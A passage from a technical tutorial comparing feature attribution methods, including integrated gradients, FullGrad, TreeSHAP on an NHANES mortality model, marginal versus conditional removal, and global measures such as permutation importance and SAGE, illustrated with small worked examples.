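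Sensitivities, on the other hand, describe the rule the model applies to this input. At (1.5, 1.5), raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds only 0.1, yet integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. The ranking isn't an error, because 4 of the 6 units of output accumulate before the line reaches (1, 1), where $x_2$ has the larger weight. But the model computes 3 × 1.5 + 1.5 at this point, so most of the explanation concerns a rule that doesn't apply here. Contributions are therefore a poor guide to the effects of small changes, and a later theorem generalizes this difficulty to methods that are both complete and linear.

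Gradients reliably predict the effect of a change only within the current region. At (1.05, 1.05) the output is 4.2. Going by the gradient, lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 should reduce the output by 0.3, but it falls to 0. Occlusion detects this kind of collapse, although it can't show how small a change would cause it.

### Full-gradients: scoring the biases too

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to use more numbers. For a network of rectified linear units with inputs $x_i$ and biases $b_j$, they prove that

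$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradients and the bias terms $b_j\,\partial f/\partial b_j$. Both parts are constant within a linear region, so the representation has weak dependence. It is also complete, because the formula recovers the output exactly.

The saturating function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ shows how this works. It has two biases, both equal to 1, one outside the maximum and one inside. At $x = 2$, the input term is 0, the outer bias contributes 1 and the inner bias contributes 0. At $x = 0.5$, the input term is 0.5 and the biases contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. In both cases the terms add up to the output without a baseline. However, at $x = 2$ the whole output is attributed to the outer bias, which is a constant, so the attribution to $x$ is still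 0.

The bias scores also depend on how the network is written. The function $x - \max(0, x - 1)$ has the same output as the previous one for every $x$, but at $x = 0.5$ its single bias has a score of 0, while the biases in the previous version have scores of 1 and −1. Only the sum of the bias scores depends on the function alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence a defect because they require two networks with identical outputs to receive identical attributions.

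A modern network has so many biases that a list of their scores is hard to read. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret condense the list into a map called FullGrad. Each bias term of a convolutional layer has a position in the image, so they can rescale the terms, take absolute values and add them to the input map. In their tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed an ImageNet classifier's output less than blacking out the pixels ranked lowest by each of the four rival methods. But FullGrad still gives one number per pixel, so the theorem applies to it. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as exactly complete, but as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, that is true of the full-gradients and not of the map.

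The condensed map is also of little use for tables. In an ordinary fully connected network, every neuron depends on every column, so a neuron's bias score can't be assigned to any single column. For transformers, *LibraGrad* (2024) finds that some layers break the exact decomposition into input and bias terms.

### Choosing the baseline

*FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline for integrated gradients is "not a benign implementation detail". Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0) to (2, 2) puts it in the same region as all three inputs. The scores are then the gradient times the distance from (2, 2):

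| Input | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 2) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (6, 2) | (8, 4) |

At (1.5, 1.5), both signs change, and $x_1$ now has the larger absolute score. Both columns are correct, but one accounts for the difference between the output of 6 and 0, and the other for the difference between 6 and 8.

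Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for the output itself. This doesn't determine which baseline to use, because many inputs may qualify. In the example, every point with one coordinate above 1 and the other at most 1 also qualifies.

A common remedy, known as expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. The last column of the table averages over two. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but one must still choose which rows to draw from, and the average can hide that the individual comparisons point in opposite directions, as they do at (1.5, 1.5).

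### Choosing the path

The straight-line path is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey note that for a differentiable model, the path affects how the credit is divided but not the total, which depends only on the endpoints. The two orders in the Shapley calculation are also paths, along the edges of the square between (0, 0) and (4, 4). If we count the jumps, moving $x_1$ first gives (0, 16), moving $x_2$ first gives (16, 0), and the diagonal gives (10, 6).

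Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples. It shows that the claim does hold among paths on which no feature reverses direction, if we also require that changing a feature's units or zero point leave its score unchanged. That requirement is attractive for tables, where units are arbitrary, but it doesn't make the points along the line any more realistic.

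The straight line can also pick up effects from parts of the model that have little to do with the input. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* demonstrates this by moving a small bump in a function around a circle while explaining a fixed point far from the bump. The integrated-gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, an effect the paper calls a shadow. Its own method, which reveals each feature gradually, reduced the shadows but didn't remove them. On three tables (bicycle hire, Californian house prices and wine quality), its scores were two to three times as stable as those of integrated gradients under small changes to the input. But it took about 1.5 seconds per row on the bicycle data, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for integrated gradients.

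Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines placed along it. With evenly spread baselines, this amounts to weighting each gradient by how far along the line it lies, so gradients near the input count most. For the example function the scores at $(a, a)$ become

$$\left(\frac{3a}{2} - \frac{1}{a},\; \frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

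or about (1.58, 1.42), (2.5, 1.5) and (5.75, 2.25) at the three inputs. Now $x_1$ comes first every time, in agreement with the gradient. The reversal has only moved, however, since $x_2$ still comes first when $a$ is between 1 and about 1.41. The scores also add up to only half the output here, because the method measures the change from the average output along the line.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that their weighting cuts the variance caused by random noise in the gradients to a third. But for a linear model the weighting also halves every score, and simply dividing ordinary integrated gradients by two would cut the variance even further, to a quarter.

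Other methods bend the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes some that move the features with small gradients first, and others that use a generative model to keep the intermediate points close to real data. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for a path that avoids steep regions. They trained a network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. Its output was nearly constant within each crescent, but integrated gradients gave very different scores to points in the same crescent, in some cases scoring one coordinate as strongly positive and the other as strongly negative. The scores were much more even with their curved paths.

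Salek and Enguehard want to rule out such cancellation by requiring the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. They present a theorem that a path meets this requirement exactly when it is a shortest path. The length of a path here is the total amount by which the output moves up and down along it. The theorem fails for $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line is a shortest path, since the output rises steadily along it. But the slopes are constant, so every path gives the scores (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. The requirement is also questionable, because features often push the output in opposite directions, and an explanation should be able to show this.

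Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the same path but divide the change in output at each step using weights that grow with the squared gradient and stay close to equal unless some gradients stand out. On images, the scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, while the average lead on tests of faithfulness was only 0.44%. The drawback of this stability is that even a feature the model doesn't use gets some credit, because the weights are never zero. This matters more for a table with few columns. For $f = x_1$ with a second, unused feature, the paper's recommended setting gives the unused feature 42% of the credit, where ordinary integrated gradients would give it none.

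## Predicting mortality from a health survey: attributions for decision trees

A decision tree sends each row through a series of splits, such as "age over 60", to a leaf, and every row in the same leaf gets the same output. Gradient saliency is therefore zero for almost every row. Integrated gradients gives zero too, even if the output jumps several times between the baseline and the input.

This is a serious gap because tree models are very common for tabular data. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, while gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes such ensembles as widely used for classification and regression. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found that gradient-boosted trees were more accurate than linear models and neural networks on the three medical datasets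 they tested. They explained the trees' predictions with TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values without gradients.

### A tree with two splits

Suppose a tree predicts a risk score from age and systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. It splits on age first, and on blood pressure only for people over 60. Its training data consist of 100 people:

| Group | People | Risk score |
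|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or under | 60 | 2 |
| Over 60, blood pressure 140 or below | 10 | 6 |
| Over 60, blood pressure above 140 | 30 | 10 |

The average score is 4.8. A 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 has a score of 10, so the attributions for the two features must add up to the difference, 5.2.

Shapley values require $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. TreeSHAP estimates it from the tree itself. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the person's own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training people who went that way. For the 70-year-old, this gives

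$$v(\varnothing) = 4.8, \qquad v(\{\text{age}\}) = \frac{10 \cdot 6 + 30 \cdot 10}{40} = 9,$$

$$v(\{\text{pressure}\}) = 0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 10 = 5.2, \qquad v(\{\text{age}, \text{pressure}\}) = 10.$$

If we reveal age first, the output rises by 4.2, and blood pressure then adds 1. If we reveal blood pressure first, it adds 0.4 and age then adds 4.8. Averaging the two orders gives 4.5 for age and 0.7 for blood pressure.

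This calculation walks through the tree once for every set of features, which is hopeless for a large table. With 79 features there are about $6 \times 10^{23}$ sets. TreeSHAP walks through the tree only once and works out at each leaf what all the sets together contribute. For each feature $i$ on the way to a leaf, it keeps two numbers. One is $o_i$, which is 1 if the person's own value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. The other is $z_i$, the share of training people at that split who went towards the leaf. When the path to a leaf with output $c$ contains two features, $i$ and $j$, the leaf adds this amount to the score of feature $i$:

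$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_j + o_j)\,(o_i - z_i)\,c$$

The first leaf has only age on its path, so it adds $(0 - 0.6) \times 2 = -1.2$ to the score for age and nothing to the score for blood pressure. Adding up the leaves gives the same answer as before:

| Leaf | Added to age | Added to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or under | −1.2 | 0 |
| Over 60, blood pressure 140 or below | 0.45 | −1.05 |
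| Over 60, blood pressure above 140 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0.7 |

For longer paths, the algorithm also tracks the number of features in each set, because the Shapley weights depend on that number. The scores for an ensemble are the sums of the scores for its trees. The number of steps grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the largest depth. For the mortality model described below, this product is about 1.7 million.

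An older shortcut, which Saabas never formally published, uses only the order in which the features appear on the person's path. It would give 4.2 for age and 1 for blood pressure. Lundberg and colleagues found that it gives too little credit to features near the top of a tree. Suppose a tree's output is 80 for people with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, and half of all people have each symptom, independently of the other. If the tree checks for fever first, then for a person with both symptoms the average output rises from 20 to 40 once we know about the fever, and to 80 once we know about the cough. The shortcut therefore gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough, although the two symptoms have identical roles and each has a Shapley value of 30.

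Lundberg and colleagues also asked 33 people to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. The consensus matched the Shapley values in all 12 cases and differed from the shortcut's attributions in several. The trees that produced the scores had only two levels of splits, so the experiment shows that people find the Shapley division natural when they can follow the whole model.

### Twenty years of deaths

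The first National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, NHANES I, examined 23,808 people in the United States between 1971 and 1974. A follow-up study established which of them had died by 1992. Lundberg and colleagues kept the 14,407 people who had follow-up data and common health measurements, of whom 4,785 had died. Their dataset had 79 features for each person.

The model consisted of 6,765 gradient-boosted trees, each at most four splits deep. It predicted the logarithm of a person's hazard, meaning their death rate relative to a common baseline. Contributions add on this logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies the death rate. A contribution of 0.6 makes it about 1.8 times as high.

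Lundberg and colleagues computed SHAP values for individual people and combined them in a **summary plot**. The plot has a row for each feature, with one dot per person. A dot's horizontal position shows how much the feature raised or lowered that person's predicted risk, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low or high. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. A bar chart next to the plot ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP value.

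Age mattered most, followed by sex. Being a man rather than a woman added about 0.6 to the log hazard, about as much as seven extra years of age. Blood protein had a short bar because its importance was low overall, but high levels greatly increased the predicted risk for a small number of people. These people appear as a long tail of dots to the right in the blood protein row of the summary plot.

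A bar chart can't show this because it combines the size of an effect with how common it is, which Lundberg and colleagues call its magnitude and prevalence. A feature that adds 2 to the log hazard of one person in 100 has the same average absolute score, 0.02, as a feature that changes everyone's by 0.02. The first multiplies that one person's death rate by more than seven, while the second barely changes anyone's. A doctor who used the bar chart to choose which test results to look at would miss the patient whose main warning sign was blood protein.

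The scores for many of the medical measurements had long tails, always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there are many more ways to die unusually early than to live unusually long. This is plausible, but the scores describe the model's predictions and don't show what caused the deaths. For example, high blood protein might be a sign of an illness that none of the 79 columns records.

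The same measurement could also have different effects on different people. Among people with a blood pressure of 180, its contribution ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and it was larger for younger people. To separate such interactions from a feature's own effect, Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values. In the example tree, the interaction between age and blood pressure for the 70-year-old is

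$$v(\{\text{age}, \text{pressure}\}) - v(\{\text{age}\}) - v(\{\text{pressure}\}) + v(\varnothing) = 10 - 9 - 5.2 + 4.8 = 0.6.$$

Each feature gets half of this, leaving main effects of 4.2 for age and 0.4 for blood pressure. In the mortality model, the interaction values showed that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60. The ordinary scores did not show this clearly, because being male increased the predicted risk at every age.

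Medical researchers still use these plots. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning* predicts deaths among older Chileans with pneumonia and includes both a summary plot for the whole population and separate charts for individual patients. In *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, each dot represents a child with sepsis.

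### What it means to remove a column

Every person has an age and a blood pressure, and a tree needs a value at each split. Removing a feature from a table row therefore has to mean averaging over values it might have had. Marginal removal takes those values from any row in the data, and conditional removal only from rows that match the known values:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

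Here $x_S$ contains the person's known values, $X$ is a random row and $X_{\bar S}$ contains that row's values for the remaining features.

The two methods give different scores in the example if blood pressure tends to rise with age. Suppose 10 of the 60 younger people and 30 of the 40 older people have a blood pressure above 140. When only the age of the 70-year-old is known, marginal removal draws a blood pressure from all 100 people, 40 of whom have high values, so the expected output is $0.4 \cdot 10 + 0.6 \cdot 6 = 7.6$. Conditional removal draws only from people over 60, treating them all as alike, and gives 9. When only the blood pressure is known, marginal removal gives 5.2, but conditional removal gives 8, because three-quarters of the people with high blood pressure are over 60.

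The version of TreeSHAP described above, called path-dependent, does not consistently match either conditional or marginal removal. It gives 9 when only age is known, as conditional removal does, but 5.2 when only blood pressure is known, as marginal removal does. The order of the splits in the tree determines which method it resembles.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, demonstrate the consequences with two trees that compute exactly the same function. For a sizeable share of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first depending on which tree it explains. The same thing happens if we rewrite the example tree so that it splits on blood pressure first and then on age, with the same output for every person. These are the scores for the 70-year-old, with age first in each pair:

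| Method | Tree that splits on age first | Tree that splits on blood pressure first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 4.5; 0.7 | 2.4; 2.8 |
| Marginal removal | 3.8; 1.4 | 3.8; 1.4 |
| Conditional removal | 3.1; 2.1 | 3.1; 2.1 |

This is a strong reason to avoid the path-dependent version when features are correlated. Filom and colleagues note that the TreeSHAP software now uses marginal removal by default. Marginal removal needs a set of background rows, and the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. More rows make the scores more accurate but slower to compute. For CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program whose trees use the same split across each level, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that gives marginal Shapley values without background rows.

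The main objection to marginal removal is that it can create impossible patients. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a patient with anaemia but a normal haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. The model's output for such a patient is largely arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. Two models could give the same output for every real patient and still get different marginal scores because their outputs differ for impossible ones.

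Conditional removal has the opposite problem, since it can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose we add a retirement column to the example, and that everyone over 60 is retired and nobody else is. The tree ignores this column, but retirement status reveals a person's age group, so conditional removal gives age, retirement and blood pressure 1.73 each. Marginal removal gives retirement 0 and leaves the other scores at 3.8 and 1.4.

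Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in later waves of the health survey. They used data on 25,535 people from 1999 to 2014 and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. With marginal removal, body mass index scored zero for everyone. With conditional removal, it received credit, and the scores of the other features tended to shrink. An analyst can therefore change people's conditional scores by adding a feature to the explanation, without changing the model.

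### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. They call marginal removal "true to the model" because it credits only features that affect the model's output, and conditional removal "true to the data" because it also reflects how the features vary together.

The case for marginal removal is strongest when a person wants to know why a particular model made a decision about them. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values.

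Marginal removal was certain to do best on this model, though, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the log odds of default change when the feature moves to the average. The experiment illustrates why marginal scores matter to someone who plans to change the model's output, but it provides less evidence about whether an applicant could change one feature while everything else stayed the same.

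Conditional removal makes most sense when the model is used only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the wrong gene is kept, marginal removal gives a score of zero to the gene that affects the response. Conditional removal spreads the attribution across the group, and it identified more of the 40 genes than marginal removal did.

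An analyst can also solve this problem by changing the model. An elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, while conditional removal took six hours to calculate. Conditional removal also spreads credit to correlated genes that have no effect on the response, so a high score is a reason to test a gene in the laboratory but is not evidence that the gene affects the response.

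Conditional scores may also help to detect bias. If a lender leaves a sensitive feature out of its model but includes columns correlated with it, the sensitive feature can still receive a nonzero conditional score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal such substitutes. A nonzero score shows that the feature carries information about the model's output, not that the model uses it.

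### Trends that depend on the calculation

Two exact Shapley calculations can suggest different medical patterns even for the same people and model. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) object in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that TreeSHAP can credit a feature that is not on a person's path through the tree. In the example tree that splits on age first, a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 reaches a leaf without any split on blood pressure. TreeSHAP still gives blood pressure a score of 0.2, because blood pressure would affect the expected output if the person's age were unknown.

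Their alternative, called Eject, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns the average output at that point. It gives the 50-year-old's blood pressure a score of 0. Its scores are still exact Shapley values, but for a different $v(S)$.

Campbell and colleagues compared the methods on NHANES I. They trained 100 boosted trees on 27 features from 500 people to predict survival over ten years. The model was 83% accurate on another 659 people. For some people the model predicted would die, TreeSHAP's scores for age were about 50% larger than Eject's, and in at least one case the methods ranked different features as most important.

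They also plotted each person's score for a feature against its value. With TreeSHAP, higher pulse pressure (the gap between the two blood pressure numbers) went with lower predicted risk, and both low and high counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, went with higher risk. These trends were much less clear with Eject, so whether a researcher reports a pattern or misses it could depend on the method used.

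Campbell and colleagues suggest that TreeSHAP shows clearer trends because it also averages over parts of the trees that a person's path does not reach. An informative feature is likely to have a similar effect in many parts of the trees, which would strengthen its score, while the effects of an uninformative feature would tend to cancel out. If so, TreeSHAP's trends are useful for seeing what the ensemble learned from the data as a whole, but some of a person's score comes from splits that did not affect that person's prediction.

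Eject's scores depend on how the tree is written, because that determines which features are on a path. If the example tree splits on blood pressure first, Eject gives the 50-year-old's blood pressure a score of 0.2 instead of 0. For the 70-year-old, the scores change from 4.7 for age and 0.5 for blood pressure to 1.0 and 4.2, although the function is the same. Filom and colleagues found this flaw in both Eject and path-dependent TreeSHAP. Marginal removal avoids it but doesn't meet Campbell and colleagues' requirement that features off the path get no credit. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments, the difference between the scores from marginal removal and path-dependent TreeSHAP was tiny compared with the gap between TreeSHAP and Eject.

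### Attributions with tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models now compete with tree ensembles. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes these models as transformers pretrained on large collections of synthetic tables, and reports that they often predict better than boosted trees. The best-known, TabPFN, takes a whole training table as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training.

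This makes TabPFN useful for conditional removal. The expected output given some known features is the prediction from those features with the lowest expected squared error, so an analyst can estimate $v(S)$ by training a regression to predict the model's output from the columns in $S$. But a table with 14 columns has 16,384 subsets of columns, and training a neural network for each takes too long. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN for these regressions instead.

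TabPFN was the most accurate method on three of Olsen and Christensen's five test tables, where the explained models were smooth. On a table of abalone measurements, it reduced the error of the best earlier method by about 3% and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, though it ran on a faster type of processor. It did worse on the other two tables, where the explained models were tree ensembles. On one of these, a table of wines, the best version of TabPFN had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for regressions that used random forests, though Olsen and Christensen call the difference slight. Assuming that the features were independent gave 0.145. Tree-based regressions therefore seem the better choice for a model like the mortality ensemble, whose output changes in steps.

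In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) built ShapPFN, a model that produces predictions and attributions together. Its output is the sum of a base value and a score for each feature, so completeness holds automatically. During training, they replaced some features with values from random rows, as in marginal removal, and penalized the model when the scores of the remaining features didn't add up to its average output on the altered rows.

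On 14 tables, ShapPFN's scores agreed closely with those of KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values by running a model on many altered inputs. ShapPFN's scores explained 96% of the variance in KernelSHAP's ($R^2 = 0.963$). The cosine similarity between the two sets, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, was 0.987. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. Without the penalty, $R^2$ fell to 0.179, so an additive design alone does not produce Shapley values.

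ShapPFN lost little accuracy. Its average ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.848, the same as that of a similar small model without built-in explanations. The full TabPFN reached 0.872. However, Sena and Azevedo compared the attributions only on tables with few columns, because KernelSHAP is too slow for larger ones. ShapPFN's attributions also apply only to its own predictions, so a hospital that already uses a tree ensemble would have to replace its model to use them.

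ExplainerPFN (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions from a table and a model's predictions for the rows, without access to the model itself. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained it on synthetic tables for which they had calculated Shapley values, so that it could learn which attributions usually go with which patterns of data and predictions.

On 11 real tables, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's scores and the SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, and it was below 0.5 for seven of the tables. ExplainerPFN often got the direction of an effect right but got its size wrong. On census data from Alabama, for example, it overestimated how much age affected predictions of who had public health insurance.

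Fonseca and Stoyanovich aim for attributions that are true to the data, because models that give the same predictions for a table can have different Shapley values. This also makes their test hard to interpret, since a low correlation with one random forest's scores could mean that ExplainerPFN's scores are wrong for the data or that the forest used the features in an unusual way. For the same reason, an auditor could not use ExplainerPFN's scores to tell whether a company's model relies on a protected characteristic or on another column correlated with it.

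## A product of two features: attributions compared with global importance

The bar chart for the mortality model turned thousands of individual attributions into one score per feature. Other measures skip the individual rows and record how much each feature adds to a model's accuracy. People call both kinds of score "feature importance", but the two can disagree completely, even for a function as simple as

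$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

Suppose that each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. There are then four possible rows, all equally common.

### Attributions that average to zero

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and vice versa, so each derivative is +1 or −1. For the Shapley values, we start from the average output, which is 0. It is still 0 if we know only $x_1$, because $x_2$ is as likely to be +1 as −1, and the same holds if we know only $x_2$. The feature revealed first therefore adds nothing, and the other one adds the whole output. Each feature comes last in one of the two orders, so

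$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1x_2$$

| Row | Output | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each of these scores averages to zero over the four rows. SHAP values with conditional removal average to zero for any model. The expected output given the features in $S$, averaged over all rows, equals the model's average output, whichever features $S$ contains. Adding a feature to $S$ therefore doesn't change this average, so the feature's mean score is zero. The same is true of marginal removal when the features are independent.

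**Mean absolute SHAP** avoids the cancellation by dropping the signs before averaging over the $n$ rows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|$$

It measures how far a feature typically moves the model's output, in either direction. Here it is 0.5 for both features.

### Adding a target

None of these calculations used a target, the true value the model is supposed to predict, but accuracy depends on one. Suppose the target $y$ equals $x_1x_2$, so the model is perfect, and we measure its error by the average of $(y - f)^2$.

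**Permutation importance**, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the rise in error when one feature's values are shuffled across rows. After we shuffle $x_1$, half of the rows still have the right value by chance and an error of 0. In the other half, the prediction has the wrong sign and is off by 2, for a squared error of 4. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2, so $x_1$ has a permutation importance of 2, as does $x_2$ by symmetry.

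**Refitting without a feature**, also called leave-one-covariate-out, trains a second model on the remaining columns and compares the two models' errors. With $x_2$ alone, the best prediction is always 0, which has an error of 1, so the importance of $x_1$ is 1.

**SAGE** divides the model's reduction in error among the features by Shapley values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), who introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as

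$$v(S) = \text{error of the average prediction} - \text{error when only } S \text{ is known}$$

The average prediction is 0 and has an error of 1. Knowing only one feature doesn't change the prediction, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$. Knowing both removes the error, so $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, and each feature gets a SAGE value of 0.5.

Permutation importance is twice as large as the result of refitting because the two methods produce different errors. The refitted model always predicts 0, so it is always off by 1. The original model still makes full-sized predictions, but from a random value, so it is right half the time and off by 2 the other half.

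If the target is instead a coin toss, +1 or −1, unrelated to either feature, and the model is unchanged, the attributions stay the same because they don't depend on the target. The model's predictions are now right half the time, with an average error of 2. Shuffling $x_1$ doesn't increase this error, so its permutation importance is 0. The average prediction still has an error of 1, so $v(\{1,2\}) = 1 - 2 = -1$ and each feature has a SAGE value of −0.5. A model refitted without $x_1$ would learn to predict 0 and have an error of 1, so refitting gives $x_1$ an importance of 1 − 2 = −1.

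| Score for each feature | Target equals $x_1x_2$ | Target is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Refitting without the feature | 1 | −1 |
| SAGE | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two values of 0.5 in the first column of scores match by coincidence. Mean absolute SHAP is in units of the output and SAGE is in units of squared error, so doubling both the model's output and the target would raise mean absolute SHAP to 1 and SAGE to 2.

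### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

A score can be local or global, and it can explain either the model's output or its accuracy. All four combinations exist, because we can also divide the reduction in error on a single row among the features. With the noise target, the error on a row where the model happens to be right falls from 1 to 0, so each feature gets +0.5. Where the model is wrong, the error rises from 1 to 4, so each feature gets −1.5.

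| | One row | All rows |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the output | Shapley value: 0.5 or −0.5 | Mean absolute SHAP: 0.5 |
| Explains the accuracy | Shapley value of the error reduction: 0.5 or −1.5 | SAGE: −0.5 |

The average of 0.5 and −1.5 is −0.5, the SAGE value. Covert and colleagues prove that the SAGE value is always the average of these row-by-row scores. They calculate it directly because going row by row took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs.

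*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) connects output and accuracy in another way. The method multiplies each row's integrated gradients by the difference between that row's target and the average target, then averages over the dataset and rescales. The scores add up to the correlation between predictions and targets. In the product example, each feature gets 0.5 when the target is $x_1x_2$, where the correlation is 1, and 0 when the target is noise. SAGE scores are negative for the noise target because SAGE penalizes the size of the errors, which correlation does not measure.

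The example also shows why testing features one at a time isn't enough. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is correlated with the target $x_1x_2$, and a model that has only one of them can do no better than guess. With 0 and 1 in place of −1 and +1, the same function is known as exclusive or. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prove that a feature can have a positive permutation importance without being associated with the target on its own, even if all the features are independent.

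### Shuffling makes rows that don't exist

Like marginal removal, shuffling can produce impossible rows when features are correlated. In an extreme case from Ewald and colleagues, the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, the two features are always identical, and the target is unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The model outputs 0 for every real row, which is the best prediction available, with an error of 1. Shuffling $x_1$ makes the output the difference between two unrelated numbers and raises the error to 3. Each feature therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although together they have no effect on any real prediction.

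Trained models can behave like this too. In a simulation with two almost identical features that had nothing to do with the target, Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions that explained 99.7% of the variance in new data. The model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero in real rows. Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time, so the two parts no longer cancelled and both features wrongly appeared relevant to the target.

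Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature's value in one row with a value drawn from rows whose other features match, so the combinations stay realistic. In the example of identical features, the replacement always equals the original, so the importance is 0. Like conditional removal, this method requires a model of how each feature depends on the others. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to build one in *xplainfi*, a paper on their R software. The simplest way is to assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but can't handle categorical features.

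Conditional versions also change what the scores mean. Suppose we add to the product example a third column, $x_3$, that is an exact copy of $x_1$. The target is $x_1x_2$, and the model still multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and does not use $x_3$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (unused copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 2 | 0 |
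| Refitting without the feature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

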